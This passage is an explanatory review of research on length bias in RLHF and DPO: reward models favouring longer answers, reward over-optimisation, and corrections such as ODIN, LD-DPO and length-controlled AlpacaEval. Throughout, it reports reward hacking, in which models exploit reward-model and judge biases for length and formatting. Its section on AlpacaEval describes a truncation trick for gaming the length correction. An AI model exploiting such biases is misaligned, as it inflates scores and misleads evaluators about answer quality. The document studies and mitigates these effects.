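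Most pairs ended up near zero, so the reward models had learned almost nothing from them. The chosen answer was nearly always the longer one in pairs with large positive numbers and the shorter one in pairs with large negative numbers. In the negative pairs, the reward model scored the rejected answer much higher because it was longer. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where length also explained the largest share of the gain from PPO.

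Singhal and colleagues concluded that a fairly small number of easy examples may have an outsized effect. Many comparisons are close or depend on facts that a 7-billion-parameter model hasn't learned. Length is visible in every pair and predicts the label slightly better than chance, so the model learns to use it first, then applies it everywhere.

One of their experiments suggests that this account is incomplete. They trained new reward models on about half of each dataset, leaving out the pairs that the first model had learned most confidently. If those easy pairs had caused the bias, most of it should have disappeared. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

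### Attempts to stop the growth

The researchers also tried to prevent the increase in length, first by changing PPO. Raising the KL penalty reduced the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's only 45% of the time. Rescaling the rewards to keep each batch's scores in a similar range worked better. Those answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of the time, so ordinary PPO had added about 100 tokens per answer for almost no benefit that the judges could detect.

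A direct penalty on length was less reliable. It added $(1 - \ell(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to each answer's score, where $N$ was the SFT model's average length and $\sigma$ was the recent standard deviation of the scores. An answer twice as long as the SFT average lost one standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, PPO still worked, and the answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 for ordinary PPO and 59 for SFT. But they beat ordinary PPO's answers 44% of the time. None of the changes to PPO kept answers as short as the SFT model's.

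Changing the preference data had larger and more varied effects. In one experiment, the researchers balanced each dataset by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers were equally likely to be the chosen ones. The results differed greatly between datasets:

- On WebGPT, the new reward model agreed with the labels only 52.6% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, so the researchers didn't use it for PPO. Without length, it had learned almost nothing.
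- On RLCD, the correlation between length and score hardly changed, at 0.62. The reward model may have learned to favour something that usually comes with length, such as detail.
- On Stack Exchange, the correlation disappeared. After PPO, answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.

The Stack Exchange result shows that PPO doesn't inherently lengthen answers. With the same algorithm and starting model, changing the comparisons was enough to make the answers shorter than the SFT model's. The judges may have liked these answers because, at 148 tokens, they usually had room to finish within the 256-token limit. Ordinary PPO's answers on this dataset tended to run on until they reached that limit, and some of the published examples stop mid-sentence.

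The researchers also added pairs in which the rejected answer belonged to a different prompt, so that the reward would depend on whether an answer was relevant. This change wasn't aimed at length, but it roughly halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT without making the reward model less accurate. After PPO, the WebGPT answers averaged 139 tokens and won 49% of the time against ordinary PPO's. On Stack Exchange, the answers stayed long, at 256 tokens, but won 58% of the time. On RLCD, they were longer than ordinary PPO's and won only 44% of the time.

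*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that a length penalty can also have side effects. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. They argue that reward models give higher scores to several superficial features at once, so penalising one can push the model towards another.

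### Small models, automatic judges and informative answers

Singhal and colleagues' results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and three public datasets, and the researchers warned that larger commercial models might behave differently. They also trained reward models with 13 billion parameters, which were only slightly more accurate. Newer reward models still seem to favour longer answers, but less strongly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27 for two 8-billion-parameter reward models. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. Its reward model scored the longest answer highest 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which covered only answers to the same prompt.

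The researchers also saved memory by using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. This probably doesn't explain the growth in length, because AlpacaFarm's PPO models had all their parameters trained and also wrote longer answers. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) compared a LoRA model with AlpacaFarm's published PPO model and found almost the same win rates against text-davinci-003, 47.5% and 46.7%. They could also remove the KL penalty without lowering the win rate. In the length-only experiment, removing it did lower the win rate on two datasets, so a learned reward model may help keep answers sensible.

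The kind of preference matters more. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO didn't make answers longer. Refusals are short and usually harmless. DPO, however, lengthened answers on all three helpfulness datasets. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites the length-only result as evidence that an apparent gain in quality can be mostly a gain in length. It also notes that this evidence comes entirely from chat models trained with RLHF.

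A more serious weakness of Singhal and colleagues' experiments is that no people judged the answers. AlpacaFarm's automatic judges chose the longer answer 64% of the time, and a similar pool of judges produced the win rates for the length-only reward. Some of that reward's success may therefore come from the judges' bias towards longer answers. Later leaderboards tried to reduce this problem by correcting win rates for length. The bias can't explain everything, because the longest of eight SFT answers did badly with the same judges. It also doesn't affect the test with 20-token bins, which used only the reward model's scores.

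Longer answers may also be better. Singhal and colleagues accept this, and one of their WebGPT examples illustrates it. The question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent about 150 more words explaining its choice and going through the other options. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also questions whether a reward model's scores should have no correlation with length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

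Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 write answers in different ways and judge them against its normal answers. Repeating the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, as did filling an answer with broad, unrelated details. Asking for a thorough answer raised the win rate, and asking for a brief one lowered it. They concluded that length helps mainly because longer answers contain more information, which fits the poor results of the longest-of-eight baseline. However, GPT-4's judgements may differ from people's. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one.

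But the extra information in a longer answer isn't always correct. When Dubois and colleagues asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model replied in ten words that the German people had made it. The PPO model trained on crowdworkers' choices wrote about 110 words on the city's history, from a medieval trading post to its division after the Second World War. It wrote that Berlin had expanded in the 19th century under "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", but Bismarck was Germany's chancellor and never the city's mayor.

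## 2024: how a small preference becomes a large change

By 2024 researchers knew that preference training made answers longer, but the preference for length in the data looked too weak to cause such a large change. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The DPO model's answers were about twice as long as either.

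The same thing happened with OpenAI's Reddit summaries, where the chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. The researchers trained models with three values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, and the outputs got longer as β got smaller. This suggests that much of the growth depends on how far training lets the model move from its starting point, and not only on what raters like.

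### The best possible model under the objective

RLHF and DPO share an objective, and its exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, also explains how a weak preference can have a large effect. Putting the reward inside the logarithm in the objective for one prompt gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big], \qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

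Training can't change $Z$, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

The effect is easiest to see with two answers, because $Z$ cancels:

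$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\times\big(e^{\,r(y_1)-r(y_2)}\big)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the quantity in the last brackets is the odds that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The optimum raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$, which is 10 if β is 0.1 and 25 if β is 0.04. Suppose a rater prefers $y_1$ only 52.5% of the time, so the odds are 1.105 to 1. If β is 0.04, the optimum raises 1.105 to the power of 25, which is about 12. The probability of $y_1$ relative to $y_2$ is then about 12 times as high in the optimal model as in the SFT model.

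### Two idealised examples

Both examples below assume that training reaches the optimum, that β is 0.04, and that only the named feature affects the reward.

In the first, 30% of the SFT model's answers contain a list, and an answer with a list earns 0.1 more reward than one without. The odds of a list under the SFT model are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by $e^{0.1/0.04}$, which is 12.2, gives odds of 5.2, so the share of answers with lists becomes

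$$\frac{0.3\,e^{2.5}}{0.3\,e^{2.5}+0.7}\approx 84\%.$$

In the second, the lengths of the SFT model's answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40, and the reward rises by 0.002 per token. Tilting a normal distribution in this way leaves its spread unchanged and moves its mean by the slope of the reward times the variance, divided by β:

$$100+\frac{0.002\times 40^2}{0.04}=180.$$

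Only about 2% of the SFT model's answers have 180 tokens or more, compared with half of the optimal model's. Raters with this preference would hardly seem biased, because they would choose the longer of two SFT answers only about 52% of the time. Labellers in every dataset that Singhal and colleagues studied chose the longer answer more often than that.

The result depends heavily on β. The table repeats both calculations with the three values that Park and colleagues used, and with 0.04.

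| β | Share of answers with lists | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 30% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 106 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 132 |
| 0.05 | 76% | 164 |
| 0.04 | 84% | 180 |

Only the ratio of the reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

SFT has no such exponent, because it reproduces the proportions in its data. Suppose the raters in these examples compared random pairs of the SFT model's answers, and the developers then ran more SFT on only the chosen answers. A model that fitted those answers perfectly would use lists 31% of the time and average about 102 tokens. AlpacaFarm's experiment fits this pattern, since more SFT on the chosen answers lengthened the model's writing much less than PPO did with the same comparisons.

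In the second example, chosen answers would be only 3.2 tokens longer than rejected ones on average, and dividing 3.2 by the β of 0.04 gives the 80-token shift in the mean. In general, the expected growth is about the gap between chosen and rejected answers divided by β, provided the preference is weak, the lengths are normally distributed and both answers in each pair come from the reference model. For Anthropic's data, where the gap is 3.9 tokens, this gives a rough estimate of 8 tokens of growth when β is 0.5, 39 when it is 0.1 and 78 when it is 0.05. The answers in the data average about 78 tokens, so with the smallest β they would double in length.

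This estimate is crude. The chosen answers have a median length of 57 tokens and a mean of 79.6, so the distribution has a long upper tail, which would make the tilt stronger. Real training also stops before the optimum. But the calculation gives growth of the right size from a gap of under four tokens, and it explains why a smaller β means longer answers. It doesn't explain all the growth that Park and colleagues saw. At a β of 0.1, the estimate is only about 50% growth, but their model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of its first pass through the data.

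### Less variety after RLHF

If optimisation multiplies the odds of whatever raters slightly prefer, a model's answers to the same prompt should become more alike. In the first example, two random answers from the SFT model either both use a list or both don't 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the optimal model. Tilting doesn't reduce every kind of variety, though, since the spread of lengths in the second example stays the same.

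In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured variety before and after RLHF. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They measured the variety of the summaries by counting distinct sequences of up to five words, adjusted for length; by using a language model to estimate how similar the sentences were in meaning; and by checking how often sentences implied or contradicted each other.

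By the first two measures, the 16 summaries of a post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT. The third measure showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, so the model was moving towards a common style whatever the post was about. The researchers also had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries by the first two measures, so choosing outputs with a reward model doesn't by itself make a model's writing uniform.

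One result goes against the tilting account. A larger KL penalty should hold the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve more variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, the summaries got worse, as expected, but summaries of the same post also became less varied. They don't explain why. PPO may not have come close to the optimum, in which case the formula needn't predict what happens when the penalty changes.

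How far the result applies to chat is also uncertain. In early tests on AlpacaFarm's models, the same researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs about a sentence long, didn't work well on long answers, especially when RLHF had made one model's answers longer than the other's. A presentation by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, lists repetitive word choice and response structure as effects of RLHF and DPO that don't occur with SFT. In its example, three stories about a doctor and a close relative all begin with "Dr. Amelia". But SFT may also affect variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the tokens a model predicts from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based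 training affect the two differently.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The tilting formula describes how a given reward changes a model's answers, but not whether it makes them better. Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a reward model's scores after the answers have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

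Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole process would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chat model against each proxy, using both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

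The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the starting model's, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger $a$ means faster improvement at first, and a larger $b$ means the decline starts sooner. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola, so its gain disappears at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, and its gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

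Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger chat model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this might depend on their settings.

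Ordinary noise can't cause the gold score to fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random error, and both follow normal distributions. Optimising the proxy then selects partly for errors that happen to raise the score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. If the error varies as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. A fall requires another cause, such as a proxy whose errors grow as answers move away from the ones it was trained on.

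Favouring length could easily be a mistake of this kind. When raters compare two answers, the longer one may often be slightly better, and a reward model that learns this may extend it to answers far longer than any the raters saw. But Gao and colleagues didn't measure length or layout, and no people judged the answers in their experiment.

DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise, but its results follow a similar curve, rising and then falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates of DPO and related methods well. Correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only thing these methods over-optimise. Smaller models, and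 models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same rise and fall, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how this pattern depends on the amount of preference data.

### Why DPO models write longer answers than any in their data

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, but Park and colleagues found that their models wrote answers whose lengths were well outside the range in that set.

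To find out why, they calculated the reward implicit in a DPO model, which is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since training began. They did this for the answers in the preference data and for new answers from the DPO model. In the preference data, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On the model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. Singhal and colleagues' separate reward models had correlations in a similar range.

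Park and colleagues concluded that DPO learns a reward that looks sound on the training data but gives longer answers higher scores outside that data, where the loss doesn't constrain it. This could explain why answers grew longer than the tilting estimate predicts, since that estimate assumes the model learns the raters' weak preference for length accurately.

However, some of the correlation may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. When a model scores its own writing, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the model tends to pick tokens that training has made more likely. A longer answer would therefore tend to get a higher total even if the model had no bias towards length. The comparison would be stronger if it included long answers written by another model.

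Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) also focus on the sum over tokens. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, they argue that DPO's loss is itself sensitive to length. An answer's probability shrinks rapidly with each extra token. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the probability of a 50-token answer would be about one in $10^{15}$, and that of a 100-token answer about one in $10^{30}$.

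Liu and colleagues calculate how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the probability of each answer:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}.$$

The loss is more sensitive to the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. If the chosen answer is longer, training mainly makes it more likely. If the rejected answer is longer, training mainly makes it less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the short chosen answer more likely. The two cases don't cancel out, so the model drifts towards longer answers.

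The derivation is correct, but it may exaggerate the effect. Training adjusts a model's parameters through the logarithms of these probabilities, and DPO's loss is equally sensitive to the logarithms for the chosen and rejected answers, whatever their lengths. This objection doesn't apply to a simpler version of the argument, which is that small changes in each token's log-probability add up to a larger total in a longer answer, unless developers normalise for length, as in Tülu 3.

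### Corrections to DPO

If a reward for length causes the long answers, removing that reward should shorten them, and any loss of quality would indicate how much the improvement depended on length. Singhal and colleagues had already tried length penalties and balanced data, with mixed results. The Allen Institute for AI later filtered preference pairs by length for its Olmo 3 models.

Park and colleagues subtracted a cost of $\lambda$ for each token from the reward, which changes the optimum to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda|y|)/\beta}/Z$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. In the idealised example about length, setting $\lambda$ to 0.002 would exactly cancel the raters' preference and keep the mean at 100 tokens. The cost leads to one extra term in the DPO loss:

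$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)+\lambda\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The new term changes how much the model learns from each pair. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With the new term, if $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens, the pair starts with a weight of 0.27 when the chosen answer is longer and 0.73 when it is shorter. At first, the model therefore learns almost three times as much from a rater's choice of a shorter answer as from a choice of a longer one.

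The new models' answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared them with the chosen answers in the data, and their win rate was slightly higher than ordinary DPO's on Anthropic's data and slightly lower on Reddit summaries. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, so if anything the test was biased against the correction.

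The researchers also compared models that wrote answers of the same length. Raising β to 0.5 keeps DPO's answers short, but it holds back every kind of change. Combining a small β with the length term kept answers just as short, and win rates were close to 20% better on Anthropic's data and 15% better on Reddit summaries. These models also moved further from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. Preference training therefore still improved the answers in other ways when length no longer earned a reward.

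In a longer run on Anthropic's data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, when its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept increasing. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, and the answers were little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model quickly learned to exploit GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler things.

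Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own, LD-DPO, which reduces the influence of any tokens in the longer answer of each pair that come after the point where the shorter answer would have ended. A weight of 1 for these extra tokens gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 ignores them. They trained three families of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 60,000 preference pairs, starting from both their own SFT models and the developers' finished chat models. The table gives the average answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval 2 for four of the six starting models, with the length-corrected win rate in brackets.

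| Starting model | Before | DPO | Park and colleagues' method | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, SFT | 220 (6.6%) | 266 (6.7%) | 198 (7.6%) | 208 (10.4%) |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 167 (8.4%) | 235 (12.6%) | 155 (12.2%) | 144 (16.8%) |
| Llama 3 8B, finished chat model | 326 (38.3%) | 393 (40.2%) | 318 (41.1%) | 308 (44.0%) |
| Qwen2 7B, finished chat model | 373 (34.1%) | 437 (35.6%) | 365 (38.9%) | 356 (40.9%) |

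DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by between 8% and 41%. LD-DPO made all six write shorter answers than before preference training, and it had the highest corrected win rate for each model. Park and colleagues' length term also shortened the answers of five models, but five of the six scored lower with it than with ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions that a language model marks. The comparison somewhat favours LD-DPO, because the researchers tried ten values of its weight but only one for the length term.

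Giving the extra tokens some weight worked better than ignoring them completely. For the finished chat models, the best weight ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence that longer answers contain things people really prefer. The best weight was higher for the more capable models, perhaps because they are better at learning from the extra text.

Another of their tests only partly supports their argument that verbosity comes mainly from raising the probability of long chosen answers. With the finished Llama 3 model, applying the correction only to chosen answers shortened the output on AlpacaEval 2 by 41 tokens, applying it only to rejected answers shortened it by 42, and applying it to both shortened it by 85.

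### Corrections to the reward model

In RLHF, researchers can try to remove length from the reward model itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did this in *ODIN* (2024). Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, one for length and one for quality. In training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer the raters chose. A second term in the loss pushes each head towards its own job:

$$\big|\operatorname{corr}(r_Q,\ell)\big|-\operatorname{corr}(r_L,\ell).$$

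Here $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the quality and length scores, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens. The term is lowest when the length score is perfectly correlated with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with length. A third term trains the two heads to use different information from the underlying network. After this training, the researchers discarded the length head and used only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

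They trained the reward model on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 for an ordinary reward model to −0.03, while accuracy on new pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some preference for longer answers still remained within pairs. The quality head gave the raters' choice the higher score in 82% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but in only 45% where they had chosen the shorter one. The ordinary reward model's figures were 87% and 39%. The quality head may still have scored detailed answers higher, like the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on balanced RLCD data.

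The researchers then used PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm to train Vicuna-7B, a chat model already trained with SFT. They compared models whose answers had about the same average length, so that differences in length wouldn't affect the result. Both GPT-4 and a group of eight students preferred the models trained with the quality head to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, though the students' guidelines listed brevity as a criterion. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Raising the KL penalty also limited length, but it kept the model closer to the SFT model and lowered its win score, much as we would expect from the tilting formula.

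In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that removing the influence of length altogether can reduce a reward model's accuracy. They repeated the experiment on the WebGPT comparisons, where their ordinary reward model agreed with the labels 62.2% of the time, the two-headed one 57.9%, and one trained on data balanced for length 59.1%. They then used the reward models for PPO training and had GPT-4o compare each resulting model's answers with those of the model trained on the ordinary reward.

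| Reward model | Mean length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Two-headed | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adjusted to the prompt | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Ordinary PPO added 63 tokens to the SFT model's average answer. The two-headed reward model removed 55 of them while almost matching ordinary PPO's quality, so most of PPO's improvement must have come from something besides the extra length. But the two-headed model lost more often than it won on prompts where raters had tended to choose longer answers. Bu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, adds a third head that sets how much length should count based on the prompt. It kept about half of the extra length and did best overall.

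ODIN relies on a statistical correlation, which can't distinguish a wordy answer from one that is longer because it says more. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to distinguish them by editing the answers. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. One set of rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler. The other changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing details or substituting other information.

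The first set directly tests whether length decided a comparison. If a reward model prefers answer A to answer B, but not after A is shortened with its content unchanged, length was probably the reason. Kim and colleagues counted a preference as biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed it, and 47% of the reward model's preferences met that criterion. They then trained new reward models on about 412,000 pairs. In some pairs, the shortened A lost to B, and in others, an original answer beat a version of the same length with worse content.

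They used these reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO. The best model wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with an ordinary reward model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 37%, compared with 19% for the other model, and its uncorrected win rate was also higher, at 33% compared with 28%. A version of ODIN they built on the same small model shortened answers by 50%, but its corrected win rate was only 12%, below the SFT model's 17%.

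These results suggest that a model can write much less without losing quality, but it isn't clear why the new reward model worked so well. On a standard test of reward models, it picked the better of two answers 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. It was also tested on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. On pairs where the preferred answer was much shorter, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. It had stopped systematically favouring longer answers without learning to recognise better ones. The labels are also open to question, because Kim and colleagues relied on a reward model's reversals, rather than people's judgements, to infer that B was better than the shortened A.

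GPT-4o-mini edited answers to change their length while keeping their meaning, and one way it could do this was by changing their format. The new reward model may therefore have learned to ignore some formatting as well as padding.

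## 2024–2025: what raters and automatic judges reward besides length

Length and layout usually change together, so correcting for the effect of one can also remove some of the effect of the other. From 2024, researchers tried to find out which other features of an answer people and automatic judges reward. Some fitted statistical models to large collections of votes. Others edited answers to change only one feature, then had people or automatic judges choose between the versions.

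### Correcting an automatic judge

AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind many of the win rates above, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. Its developers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown similar biases in the data the developers analysed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, a model could gain a lot from the judge's biases.

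Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 23%. They corrected for this with a logistic regression, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries, but with more terms:

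$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to instruction $x$ over the baseline model $b$'s. The terms $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the two models' general strengths. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_m$ measures how closely the judge's choices follow length for model $m$. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ and $\psi$ is how much difficulty affects each model.

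Because tanh flattens out, each extra stretch of text counts for less. If $\phi_m$ is 1 and the models are otherwise equal, an answer wins 68% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and only 72% when it is two standard deviations longer.

The researchers calculated the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 42% to 52% between the concise and detailed versions.

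The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of Mistral trained with DPO, which kept the best of 16 answers and averaged 2,616 characters, went from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. The biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, as we would expect if their developers had used the leaderboard as a target.

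The new ranking also matched people's votes on Chatbot Arena more closely. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A developer could exploit the correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they are worse than the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this trick produced a corrected win rate of 25.9%, when the real one was 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on $\phi_m$, which reduced the figure to 12.2%.

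Like earlier corrections, this one can remove credit for real quality that comes with length. It also does not correct any preference for lists or bold text that is unrelated to length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. To see how much this owed to presentation, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry model that turns the site's votes into scores: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. LMSYS is the research group that ran the site. The new formula was

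$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the regression's weight for that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the differences relative, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a tiny one. The table gives the weights and those from an April 2025 update.

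| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, without length | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

A weight of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the weight for lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists on Chatbot Arena may be a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

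Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The changes were similar on difficult prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

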